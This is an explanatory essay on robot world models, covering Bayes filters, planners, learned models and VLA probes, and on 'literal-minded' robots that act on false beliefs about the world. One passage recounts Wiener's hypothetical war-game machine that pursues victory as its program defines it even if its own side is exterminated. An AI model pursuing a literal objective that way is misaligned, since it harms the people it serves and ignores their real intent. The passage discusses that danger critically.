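# Robot world models and the gap between what a robot believes and the actual world

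## How a robot represents its surroundings

A hospital delivery robot carries medicines and specimens along corridors it shares with nurses, patients and visitors, and it has to slow down when people are near. To do that, its software needs a record of where the people are, which it can build only from sensor data and information its makers stored beforehand. This record is part of the robot's world model. In the broad sense, a world model is everything the software holds about the robot's surroundings and how they change, whether as maps, object lists, stated facts or the numbers inside a neural network. The robot uses this model to choose its speed, so if the model is wrong, the robot may move too fast near people.

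Toyota has run 24 hospital transport robots, named Potaro, at a hospital in Toyota City since 2023, and by January 2026 they had travelled 27,000 km. According to Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*, the earlier software slowed and stopped the robot when anything appeared on its path, and planned a new route if the way stayed blocked. It could not tell people from objects. This caused few problems in staff areas, where people knew the robot and stepped aside, but the robot often got stuck among patients. The engineers then added a function that estimates each person's position and velocity from a fisheye camera and a 2D lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in one plane. In laboratory trials, the improved robot started to change course about six metres before passing someone coming the other way.

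The older Potaro could stop for a person as an obstacle, but it could not have followed a rule specifically about people because its world model did not represent them.

### World state, observation and belief

Suppose a simplified robot has a lidar, a camera and sensors that count the turns of its wheels, and a nurse is crouching behind a linen trolley ten metres ahead. The world state is how things actually are around the robot, whether or not it has sensed them, so it includes the nurse. The observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. Here it is a row of distances and an image, both of which show the front of the trolley but not the nurse. The belief is the robot's current estimate of the world state, including any uncertainty attached to it. In this case, it might contain a stationary object at ten metres and, if the designers provided for it, some probability that somebody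 is behind the object.

The belief is the part of the world model that changes from moment to moment. The other parts, such as the floor plan or a rule about how fast people walk, change slowly or not at all.

In practice, no single program keeps all of this up to date. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose object detector processes about 30 camera frames a second, while its three-dimensional map changes only about twice a second. A planner running 10 times a second uses the latest output from each. So even a well-built belief combines estimates of different ages.

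### The Bayes filter

The standard method for keeping a belief current is the Bayes filter, which stores a probability for every state the robot might be in. It repeatedly predicts where the last action has taken the robot, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. Several widely used estimators, including the Kalman filter and the particle filter, are versions of it that make the computation manageable.

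Write *x* for the state, *u* for the action and *z* for the observation, with *t* counting time steps. The prediction is

$$\overline{bel}(x_t) = \sum_{x_{t-1}} p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_t)\; bel(x_{t-1})$$

For each possible new state, the filter goes through all the old states, multiplies the probability of each by the chance that the action led from there to the new state, and adds up the products. (Where the state varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) Wheels slip and motors are inexact, so this step usually spreads the belief out. The correction is

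$$bel(x_t) = \eta\; p(z_t \mid x_t)\; \overline{bel}(x_t)$$

The filter multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the chance of getting this observation in that state. The factor η rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the delivery robot starts beside a stretch of bare wall, certain of its position, and drives toward the next door. The floor is slippery, and its motion model gives it an even chance of reaching the door or stopping short. After the prediction step, the belief is 0.5 for "at a door" and 0.5 for "at a wall". The robot's door sensor reports a door with probability 0.8 at a door and 0.1 at a wall. It now reports a door. Multiplying each belief by the probability of that report gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the door and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the wall. Dividing 0.40 by the sum, 0.45, raises the belief that the robot is at a door from 0.5 to about 0.89. If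 the robot stays where it is and the sensor reports a door again, the belief rises to about 0.98.

*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) follows the same process along a whole corridor. The robot isn't told where in the corridor it is, so every position starts out equally probable. When it sees a door, the probability rises beside every door. When it moves a metre, the pattern of probabilities shifts along with it and blurs. It then sees a door again, and most of the probability gathers at one place because few positions fit both sightings.

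The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the 0.8 and the 0.1, which an engineer measured or guessed. With 0.4 in place of 0.1, the same report would have raised the belief only to 0.67, and nothing in the calculation shows which figure is more accurate. The list of possible places is also an assumption. It contains only door and wall, and η makes their probabilities sum to one after every report. An open lift is not on the list, so no series of sensor reports can give it any probability.

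The filter also assumes that each observation depends only on the current state, which is why it can count the second door report as fresh evidence. Fox and colleagues call this the Markov assumption, or static world assumption. In their setting, it means that only the robot's location systematically affects its sensor readings. They point out that people in the building violate this assumption, since a crowd can block the sensors for a long time. They therefore updated the robot's position estimate only with readings that probably came from objects on the map. Using this method, two robots named Rhino and Minerva found their way through crowded museums as tour guides. The robot selects these readings using the map and its current belief.

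### Maps, object lists and stated facts

The designer chooses what the state *x* contains. For navigation, it is the robot's position and heading on a map. Fox and colleagues divide the floor into cells between 10 and 40 cm wide and the heading into steps of 2 or 5 degrees, and store a probability for each combination. At the finest setting, a corridor 50 metres long and 2.5 metres wide requires 2.25 million probabilities. These cover only the robot's own position and heading, so the people in the corridor are not represented.

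A robot records people in a list of tracked objects. A typical entry holds a position, a velocity, a category such as "person" or "bed", and perhaps a confidence score. The newer Potaro keeps estimates of this kind, so a rule about slowing down near people becomes a simple check for an entry marked "person" within a set distance.

A robot that fetches things needs to represent more than positions. It may have to find out which cupboard holds the infusion sets and whether that cupboard is open. Planning programs work with explicit facts like these. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has a graph of rooms, locations and objects, and a definition of each action. The action "pick" requires the robot's hand to be empty and the robot and object to be at the same location. After the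 action, the planner deletes the fact that the object is at that location and adds the fact that the robot is holding it. In this notation, an action always has its listed effects.

Xiao and colleagues formally distinguish the robot's model from the true model of the environment, which is unknown to the robot and may contain objects and effects that the robot's model lacks. Their system fills gaps in the robot's model with hypotheses from a language model, for instance that there may be a plate in a certain refrigerator. The system marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, and most hypotheses come with a condition for checking them. To check for the plate, the robot has to be at the refrigerator with the door open. The system treats a hypothesis without such a condition as true from the start.

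An engineer can print and read any of these models. If the delivery robot drives too fast past a patient, the log will show whether the list had an entry for that patient.

### Learned world models and vision-language-action models

Machine-learning researchers use the term "world model" more narrowly, though not consistently. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that recent papers have applied it to video predictors and even to whatever predictive structure may be hidden inside a large control network. The common core is a learned world model: a neural network trained to predict what the robot will observe after a given action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define it by a formula which, without its reward terms and in the letters of the Bayes filter, reads

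$$p_\theta(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t,\, u_{t+1:t+H})$$

Here *h* is the history of observations and actions so far, *H* is the number of steps the network looks ahead, and θ stands for the network's trained parameters. The formula serves the same purpose as the filter's prediction step but covers a longer period. An engineer chose what *x* means in the filter, whereas in a learned model *x* can be the pixels of future camera images, as in the early system Deep Visual Foresight, or a compact "latent" state, a list of numbers that only the network uses. Later systems such as PlaNet and Dreamer switched to latent states because a planner can then compare possible futures without generating an image of each. A person can look for the nurse in predicted images, but can't inspect a latent state this way unless someone trains a decoder for it.

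Robots use these networks to compare candidate actions before moving, and developers use them as simulators to train and test control software. Hospital robots have begun to use them too. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent Robotics' Moxi delivery robots have worked in more than 25 hospitals, and in August 2026 the company began shipping a new version with what it calls a Robotic World Model. It plans to improve the model with experience from the whole fleet. In its announcement, the company explains what the model is for but gives little detail about how it represents a corridor.

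A vision-language-action model, or VLA, can work without prediction. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Developers start from a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. At each step, the network receives the current images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short series of movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

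Most of these VLAs also receive information only about the present moment. If a nurse steps behind the trolley, the next image no longer shows the nurse, and a VLA of this kind has no stored record that the nurse is there. Wang and colleagues note more generally that mapping observations directly to actions provides no explicit mechanism for tracking state. Some navigation models are exceptions, which matters for a robot that drives down corridors. Of the seven that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, five use past images or extra camera views. Some newer designs combine the two families. The model π0.7, from April 2026, uses a small learned world model to generate images of intermediate goals, then acts to reach them.

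Researchers have used probes to look for traces of something like a list of beliefs in VLAs, although nobody wrote one into them. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal activity. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained 66 probes, two for each of the 33 layers they examined in the open model OpenVLA, while it moved bowls around in a simulator. The probes tested for facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the bowl is in the gripper", and in most layers they were right more than 90 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their performance, because the test included facts that were true in as few as 1 percent of the frames, and a probe can score 99 percent on a fact that rare by always predicting "false". The training data also came only from successful attempts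 at ten similar tasks. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, found that probes could partly recover how the scene was about to change, and concluded that the model has an internal world model.

A robot's internal state probably contains information about its surroundings that a probe can detect. But each probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires examples for which the right answer is already known. A hospital could check whether its robot had registered a patient in a wheelchair only if someone had thought to train a probe for wheelchairs beforehand.

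### In what sense a robot believes anything

When roboticists say a robot has a "belief," they don't imply that it is conscious. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended this usage early on. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what is known about the machine's state. He was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats.

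For the robot at the door, the word means precisely that a memory location holds the number 0.89 and the program that steers the robot reads it. Both parts are needed, so the word doesn't apply to a floor plan in a drawer, which has content that no machine acts on.

A VLA can contain information without using it to choose its movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe can read from the model π0.5 how much of a task remains. The same signal was already present in the underlying image-and-text network before it had seen any robot data, and the researchers could not use the probe to steer the robot in any meaningful way. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the robot's movements depend on the information. When a VLA drives past the linen trolley at full speed, "it believed nobody was there" may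 only describe how it drove, not a stored estimate that an engineer could look up.

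## What it means to call a robot literal-minded

A delivery robot that passes a linen trolley at full speed while a nurse is crouching behind it may be doing exactly what its makers wanted it to do in an empty corridor. In a 2009 essay on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the roboticist Robin Murphy and the cognitive engineer David Woods called robots like this literal-minded, meaning that they cannot tell whether their world model is the world they are in. Murphy and Woods credited the idea to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, though Wiener used the word mostly for a different fault.

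### What Wiener wrote

In a book first published in 1950, Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. He then wrote that any decision-making machine without the power of learning "will be completely literal-minded", and he warned against letting such a machine decide our conduct before we have examined the laws of its action. A machine with a flawless picture of the world would do the same damage if somebody gave it the same wish, because the harm in the story does not come from a mistake about the facts.

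At that point Wiener exempted machines that learn. He compared them to the genie in the bottle, which makes its own decisions and need not make the ones we would. He had dropped the exemption by *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he used the word again, calling magic "singularly literal-minded" because it grants what you ask for, whatever you intended. He expected the same of automation, and in particular of devices that learn. If a machine plays a war game to win, it will pursue victory as the program defines it, even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition.

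The idea of acting on a false picture of the world appears in both books, though Wiener didn't call it literal-mindedness. In 1950 he described a lift whose outer door opens because, according to the orders given, the lift should have arrived. If something has delayed the lift, a passenger may step into the empty shaft. The door release therefore has to depend on where the lift actually is, and Wiener called this kind of control feedback. In the later book, he wrote of armies that "the rules of the war game never catch up with the facts", so a machine that had learned from such a game could play it perfectly and still lose the war.

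So the later authors had some basis in Wiener for their idea. The definition is their own.

### The definition

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), Woods described artificial agents as literal-minded and cited Wiener's 1950 book, but did not define the word. *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006), by Woods and Erik Hollnagel, treats people and machines at work as one system. Woods has since cited its chapters on "automation surprises" and on people and computers for the idea that a machine can do the right thing in the wrong world. Murphy and Woods applied the definition to robots in 2009. In slides from a later talk, *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015), Woods stated both parts of the idea together, saying that the machine can't tell whether its model matches the world it is in, and so it did the right thing for its model "when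 it was in a different world".

The wording has hardly changed since. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Woods (2024) write in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* that a literal-minded system can't tell whether "its model of the world is the world it is actually in". Its actions are appropriate given the model but can still be harmful. They add that people have given this warning for over 70 years, which is fair if the lift shaft counts as such a warning, but not if they mean Wiener's use of the word.

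The definition requires both a lasting inability to register mismatches between the robot's world model and the actual world, and an action that is right for the model but wrong for the world. A difference counts as a mismatch only if it matters to what the robot does next. A poster missing from the robot's map of a corridor is not a mismatch, because the robot would drive the same way with or without it. A robot can have the inability for years without causing harm, as long as its model happens to fit the world.

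A replay test gives "right for the model" a fairly precise meaning. An engineer corrects the world model by hand, changes nothing else, and replays the incident. If the robot now acts acceptably, its original action was right for the model it had, and the model was at fault. For the delivery robot, the engineer would add an entry marked "person" behind the trolley and watch whether the robot slows down. If it still doesn't, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the planner or the instruction.

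### Faults that look similar

This test helps separate literal-mindedness from several other faults. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to get a specimen to the laboratory whatever happens, and the robot pushes through a group of visitors whose positions it has recorded correctly. The model needs no correction. The robot has obeyed a badly worded instruction to the letter, which is what "literal-minded" suggests in everyday English and the danger Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw. The remedy is a better instruction or a limit on what instructions can permit, neither of which would help the nurse behind the trolley.

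The Bayes filter allows for sensor noise, such as a door sensor that sometimes reports a door at a bare wall, and later readings usually correct the belief. Noise leads to literal-mindedness when the filter assumes too low an error rate, because the robot then becomes too confident in weak evidence.

A robot may also have a record of what it doesn't know. A belief split evenly between "door" and "wall" is such a record, and so is the "unknown" that Xiao and colleagues' planner attaches to an unchecked hypothesis. The software can respond to such a record by looking again. The open lift is a worse case because it was missing from the filter's list of places, so the filter has no way to record doubt about it.

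Literal-mindedness is hardest to distinguish from breakdown. The magazine article *Making Automation Work* suggests that a Metro train crash in Washington may have been caused by wet leaves on the track, which the computer's program did not cover. "The automation system functioned as it was designed," Woods says in the article. His remark shows that he distinguishes a literal-minded machine from a broken one by whether it still works as designed. But when a broken sensor feeds false data to a program that is working correctly, the program is literal-minded while the system as a whole has broken down. Dekker and Woods criticise engineers who count only the control software as the automation, which allowed many to claim after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that the automation had not failed.

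### A candle, an empty gripper and a robot that stops

A thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C. Somebody puts a candle beneath it, so the sensor reads 25 °C and the heating stays off. The reading is accurate for the air at the sensor, but the device's one built-in assumption, that this air is the same temperature as the room, is now false. The thermostat would turn the heating on if it were given the true room temperature, so it passes the test for literal-mindedness.

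McCarthy, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, could say that a thermostat with a candle near it has a false belief. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) note that a thermostat does its limited job well without supervision, at least until it is miscalibrated, and that the household kind wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that a machine's self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A candle is enough to change that situation, even when the device is intact and the room is ordinary. With a single sensor and no expectation about what it should read, the thermostat can't detect the problem. A second sensor on the opposite wall would give a different reading, and the thermostat could then detect that something was wrong.

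Suppose a robot arm is picking up a cup when somebody takes the cup away. The arm closes its gripper on air, moves to the tray and opens the gripper again. If the arm runs on a planner like Xiao and colleagues', its model contains the fact "the robot is holding the cup" once the gripper closes, and moving to the tray is the right action given that fact. This is a clear case of literal-mindedness. A simple remedy is to check whether the gripper has closed completely, which would mean it is empty.

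The same movements are harder to classify when they come from a vision-language-action model. The camera images show an empty table, so the information reached the network. But the engineer can't run the test, because the network has no known entry for the cup to correct by hand. In that case "literal-minded", like "believed", may describe only how the robot behaves.

It is clearer to call a robot literal-minded about a particular mismatch between its model and the world than to call it literal-minded altogether. For example, a robot that stops because it is unsure whether the shape ahead is a person is not being literal-minded about that shape. But the same robot might be waiting in a doorway that its map shows as open corridor, while a porter tries to get a bed through. The robot is cautious only about the uncertainty it has recorded, and it has recorded none about the doorway.

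### What "cannot tell" could mean

The words "cannot tell" cover claims of very different strength. Let $M$ be all the mismatches a robot could meet, $F$ those that its designers foresaw, and $D$ those that it detects. The definition could then mean any of the following:

- The robot never detects a mismatch: $D = \varnothing$.
- It detects only mismatches that somebody foresaw: $D \subseteq F$.
- Nobody can guarantee that it detects them all: there is no proof that $D = M$.

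As a claim about robots in general, "never" is false, and it was false in 2009. Fox and colleagues' museum robots picked out readings that probably came from people rather than from anything on the map, so they detected a difference between the map and the museum. Murphy and Woods themselves mention that a cheap robot vacuum cleaner detects stairs before it falls down them. The claim holds for some very simple devices, including the thermostat above the candle.

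The claim that a robot notices only what somebody foresaw is also too strong, at least if taken strictly. By comparing the distance its wheels have turned with the distance it has moved according to its lidar, a robot can detect that it is slipping on saline from a burst bag, even if no engineer ever thought of saline. One could reply that the engineer did foresee wheels slipping, so the claim depends on how broadly one describes what was foreseen. A more careful claim is that robots miss some of the mismatches nobody foresaw, including some that matter. Testers can check this by staging failures that the designers have not seen and counting the alarms.

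The remaining claim, that nothing guarantees a robot's beliefs match the world, is the safest, because only a proof covering every situation the robot could meet would overturn it. It is also the least informative about robots, since it applies to people too.

Wiener's argument about the monkey's paw does not depend on any of these claims. But elsewhere in the 1964 book he does rely on the problem of the unforeseen, when he says that fail-safe devices are of very little value against a danger nobody has yet recognised.

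Murphy and Woods's argument requires at most that robots miss some mismatches, although they wrote as if robots never detect any. They objected to making the robot responsible for never injuring anyone because robots cannot infallibly recognise people or interpret scenes. That objection requires only that robots are not guaranteed to get these things right. Their advice that designers prepare for disturbances nobody can predict in detail makes sense only if robots actually miss some unforeseen mismatches.

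In the 2015 slides, Woods gives people the job of aligning or repairing the "context gap" between the machine's model and the situation. This assumes more than the middle claim, because the job exists only if the machine actually misses mismatches, and it is worth assigning only if people notice some of them. The lack of a guarantee supports Dekker and Woods's claim that the risk is inescapable, but their prediction of further accidents requires actual misses. They also hold that better design can make such systems more robust, and much of that effort would be pointless if robots could never detect a mismatch.

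### Norbert's contrast

Woods calls the comparison between machines and people Norbert's contrast. In the 2002 version, artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". Woods adds that the two start from opposite points and fall back to them unless somebody outside the system keeps investing effort. On this view, an engineer can make a machine less literal-minded, but the machine will slip back when the engineer stops working on it.

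The part about having a stake is close to Wiener's warning in 1950 that people who hand their responsibility over to a machine will find it coming back to them. The phrase "disconnected from the world" does not fit his view of machines. In the same book, he contrasted the dancing figures on a music box, which have no contact with anything outside, with modern machines that have sense organs and respond to what happens around them. He thought it was a mistake to treat the music box as typical of machines.

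The more serious objection is that people also persist in false pictures of a situation. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) discuss this in *Behind Human Error* as fixation, or "cognitive lockup", in which somebody assesses a situation and fails to revise the assessment as the situation changes.

Simulated medical emergencies are useful for studying fixation because the researchers know what is wrong with the patient. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, reviewed sessions from 2014 with doctors in their first year after graduation. Two assessors found premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) at a rate of 78.6 percent and anchoring (holding on to a first impression) at 75.7 percent. Anchoring was associated with later diagnosis. The odds of these errors did not change over the year, although teamwork and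 leadership skills changed.

Strong evidence doesn't always break the fixation. *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid* simulated a heart attack during a caesarean section and made the clinical signs as conspicuous as possible, but two teams still committed to another diagnosis, amniotic fluid embolism. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, a student kept questioning the choice of intravenous fluid while the patient's blood pressure was falling. The robot arm with the missing cup failed in a similar way, carrying on with its action even though the information was available.

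*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial, studied people who were given a wrong diagnosis for a simulated patient before seeing the patient. Those who recovered from the error and those who didn't were alike in experience, knowledge and the amount of history they took. Asking a few specific questions seems to have made the difference. The paper recommends systematic history-taking that includes such key questions. This is close to what an engineer does when adding a check to a robot.

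The evidence is mixed. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a misleading handover made no difference to how long medical officers took to reach the correct diagnosis in a simulated emergency. All these studies took place in simulators, several with beginners, and none tested a machine on the same cases. They therefore can't show whether people or robots are better at noticing when their beliefs about a situation are wrong.

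They do, however, count against the claim about defaults. These doctors and students became fixed on a wrong idea without anyone working to make them rigid, and the recommended remedy was deliberate effort, so in these cases sensitivity to context is what takes effort. Norbert's contrast still holds in a weaker form. A person can look behind a trolley on a vague suspicion, even if nobody has listed trolleys as a hazard, and has reason to care about what is there. But a nurse who has just heard that the corridor is empty may share the robot's false belief and not look, even though correcting that belief was the nurse's job.

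### How the 2009 examples have aged

Murphy and Woods supported their claim by pointing to the limits of the technology at the time. They wrote that computer vision still struggled with basic perception, and that commercial systems fell short even at recognising the face of someone standing in a fixed position. Many robots that "recognised" people were responding to heat or motion, which works only in restricted settings. Machines still could not understand natural language robustly.

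The remark about language is out of date, because vision-language-action models now follow spoken instructions and open-ended conversation with a machine has become ordinary. This affects Wiener's sense of "literal-minded" more than Woods's. A robot with a language model trained on a large part of the web is far more likely to work out what a badly worded request was meant to achieve, though it may still not act on that understanding.

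Most of what Murphy and Woods wrote about recognising people is also out of date. Toyota's newer Potaro, for example, can tell people from objects. But only perfect recognition would refute their claim that robots cannot recognise people infallibly.

The definition still applies as vision and language models improve, because it mentions neither. Even a perfect detector of visible people would miss someone hidden behind a linen trolley. Better perception makes mismatches rarer, and better language models may help a robot notice some that no engineer listed, because they can suggest what a scene might contain beyond what the sensors detect. Xiao and colleagues' planner already uses a language model this way, though a wrong suggestion that the planner never checks would add a false belief to the robot's world model.

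## Ways a robot's model comes to differ from the world

A false belief can enter a robot's world model through an unchecked guess from a language model, or in many other ways. The delivery robot may hold a wrong value for a distance, put a patient in the wrong category, rely on a fact that has since changed, have no term for something on the floor, mistake its own location, or predict something that does not happen. These six kinds of mismatch overlap, and one incident can involve several. The robot's next observations are more likely to expose some kinds than others, often depending on where the robot goes because of the false belief.

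### Wrong values and wrong categories

A wrong value is a number in the model that differs from the quantity it stands for. Suppose the delivery robot's lidar is biased and reads every distance 10 cm too long. If the robot is meant to slow down two metres from a person, it will slow down at 1.9 metres. Averaging 100 readings cuts random noise to a tenth but leaves the whole 10 cm of bias, so the robot becomes more certain of the wrong figure. Because every reading from the lidar has the same bias, the robot can detect it only by comparing the readings with information from another source. For example, in a corridor that is 2.5 metres wide on the map, the measured distances to the left and right walls would add up to 2.7 metres, but the robot will detect the error only if its software compares the two widths.

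Some errors in a robot's model go unnoticed until the robot relies on the wrong value. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a catalogue of robot behaviour that is coherent but out of touch with reality, mentions misestimated friction and slope. If a robot overestimates its wheels' grip, the error may not show until it brakes hard.

A robot's model can record an object in roughly the right position but assign it the wrong category. For example, the robot may label a patient sitting still in a wheelchair as a parked trolley. The label determines which safety rules apply and how the software expects the object to move, so the robot keeps its speed and passes as closely as it would pass a trolley. Every new scan fits the label as long as the patient sits still. If the patient moves, that is evidence against the label, but by then the robot may be alongside.

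A robot can misclassify an object and still correctly forecast what will happen. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a network that controls a robot and also generates video of the predicted outcome. Its developers reviewed 20 randomly drawn failures in scenes they had altered, and traced 13 to the network's perception of the changed scene. In some of these, the robot picked up a distractor instead of the target, and the generated video had shown it doing so. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would not have revealed the error.

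### Outdated facts

An outdated fact was true when it entered the model but has since become false. For example, a robot's map shows an open door that a nurse has since closed. The robot plans a route through the doorway and drives up to it. Following the outdated map takes the robot to the one place where it can detect the error, because its lidar finds a surface where the map shows an opening.

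The software still has to correct the map. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which, each time a closure forced the car off the motorway, the sat nav directed it back on because the planner did not update its model.

The opposite error can last much longer. If the map shows the door as closed but someone has since opened it, the robot takes the long way round and never gets close enough to see the change. Howard mentions insects that stop trying to escape after a lid has blocked them repeatedly, and don't try again after the lid is removed. A robot that has learned to avoid a corridor can keep avoiding it for the same reason, unless its designers make it check occasionally.

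The robot's own actions also make facts outdated. While working on a logic for reasoning about a robot's actions, McCarthy and Hayes ran into a difficulty they named the frame problem (*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, 1969). Suppose the model contains the facts that the robot is red and that moving from A to B puts it at B. These facts alone do not imply that the robot is still red at B. Somebody has to add a statement that moving leaves colour unchanged, and a similar one for every other pair of an action and a fact it does not affect. With 50 actions and 200 facts, that could mean almost 10,000 statements.

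Planners like Xiao and colleagues' avoid this by assuming that an action changes only the facts its definition mentions. This is practical, but when a definition omits an effect, the model is updated as if that effect never happened. For example, when the robot pulls a trolley aside, the planner updates the trolley's location, but if the definition doesn't mention objects on the trolley, the model leaves a specimen box where it was before. The robot will discover this error when it goes to fetch the box. But if the trolley had been holding a fire door open, the model will still show the door as open, and the robot may have no reason to go back and check.

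### Things the model has no term for

Sometimes a robot's model cannot represent a feature of the world at all. Howard illustrates this with a robot crossing a seven-by-four grid whose middle row is icy. The planner's map has no way to record ice, so the planner treats the row as ordinary ground. The planned path runs almost straight across the grid. The robot slips, wobbles and makes a detour before it gets back on course, using more time and energy than predicted. Howard gives no measurements for this example.

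When a robot uses more energy than predicted to cross an icy patch, the difference reveals an error in its model but not the cause. Software that has no term for ice can attribute the extra energy only to factors it does include, perhaps a heavier load or a worn wheel. It may then change a value that was correct and still model the next icy patch as ordinary floor.

Glass or a person lying down may not appear in a robot's model at all. A laser beam can pass through clear glass and measure the distance to the wall behind it. A lidar that scans in one plane at knee height misses somebody lying on the floor, and a camera-based detector trained on people standing and sitting may miss them too. The robot may have no evidence that its model is wrong until it hits the glass or the person.

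In all these cases the robot acts as though a missing entry meant an empty floor. This is a form of the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined for programs that answer questions from a store of facts. Let $DB$ be the stored facts and $P(c)$ a simple statement, such as "there is a person in cell *c*". Then

$$\text{if } DB \nvdash P(c), \text{ assume } \neg P(c)$$

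If the program cannot prove a statement from what it has stored, it treats the statement as false. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so the program concludes that the flight does not go there. The assumption saves a great deal of storage, because false statements usually far outnumber true ones. A robot could hardly list every object that is absent from every part of a hospital.

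Reiter wrote that the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and thought that most applications justified this assumption. It is reasonable for an airline, which decides which flights exist and enters them itself, but nobody has that kind of control over what is in a hospital corridor.

The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes the alternative, the open-world assumption, in which an agent accepts that it does not know everything and so draws no conclusion from a lack of knowledge. A robot that applied this strictly would hardly move, because it could never rule out an undetected obstacle. Designers therefore have to choose where a missing entry should count as "absent" and where as "unknown".

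The closed-world assumption also makes it hard to store uncertainty between alternatives. Suppose the robot knows that the infusion sets are in cupboard A or cupboard B. It cannot prove that they are in A, so it assumes they are not, and it does the same for B. The model now contradicts itself. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in databases made up only of Horn clauses, which are roughly plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion. Such a database stays consistent because Horn clauses cannot express "A or B".

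A model can also lose track of something it is able to represent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out commands may then leave too little time to stop. The survey suggests that a learned model might lose such a fact because a network trained to predict task success can treat two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same reward, even if they differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely. For example, a delivery robot's model might lose the fact that a nurse has just stepped behind a trolley, because this makes no difference to most deliveries.

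### The robot in the wrong place

A robot can have a correct map and still be wrong about where it is on the map. In an extreme case, known as the kidnapped robot problem, someone carries a working robot to another location without updating its position estimate. Roboticists use this case to test whether a robot can recover after losing its position completely. For example, a hospital porter clearing a corridor might push a delivery robot into a lift and leave it one floor up. The robot would then set off for the pharmacy as if it were still on the original floor.

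How soon the robot notices depends on how different the two places look and on how much probability it still assigns to other positions. Suppose the Bayes filter assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the robot's true position and the rest to its old position. The robot is passing doors, but the map shows only wall around its old position. The door sensor described earlier is eight times as likely to report a door when facing a door as when facing a wall, so each report of a door multiplies the odds of the true position by eight. The probability of the true position is 29 percent after four reports and 77 percent after five.

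If the probability had been exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero, like that of the open lift missing from the filter's list. Particle filters can have this problem in practice because they represent the belief by a limited number of guesses. If all the guesses gather in the wrong place, none is left near the robot's true position, so developers often scatter a few new ones across the map. Fox and colleagues' method of ignoring readings that probably came from people carries a similar risk, since a robot that is wrong about its position could mistake evidence of the error for a passing crowd. If the two floors have the same layout, even a well-designed filter may not detect the error until somebody tells the robot that it has brought the medicines to the wrong ward.

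### Wrong forecasts

A model can describe the present correctly and still be wrong about what comes next. For example, a robot may predict that a visitor will keep walking and plan to pass behind them, but the visitor stops to read a sign. With a forecast this short, the next observation reveals the error, but the robot has already started to act on it.

A learned world model often predicts dozens of steps ahead with no observation in between. As *FeelWorld* (2026) explains, developers commonly train such a model to predict each step from real data. In use, it has to predict from its own previous predictions, so the error in one step becomes an error in the input to the next. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let *L* be the factor by which one step can stretch an existing error. After *H* steps the error is at most

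$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

for any *L* other than 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of 1 cm and *L* = 1.1, the bound is 16 cm after ten steps and 1.6 metres after 30. With *L* = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 cm, because each step shrinks the errors already made. A trolley rolling to a halt behaves more like the second case, and a cup balanced on the edge of a gripper more like the first.

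Measured errors can grow more slowly than this worst case. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four video models' predictions of simulated robot tasks with the true images over 128, 256 and 512 frames. Error increased with length for all four models, but even for the two where it grew most, it only about doubled as the length quadrupled.

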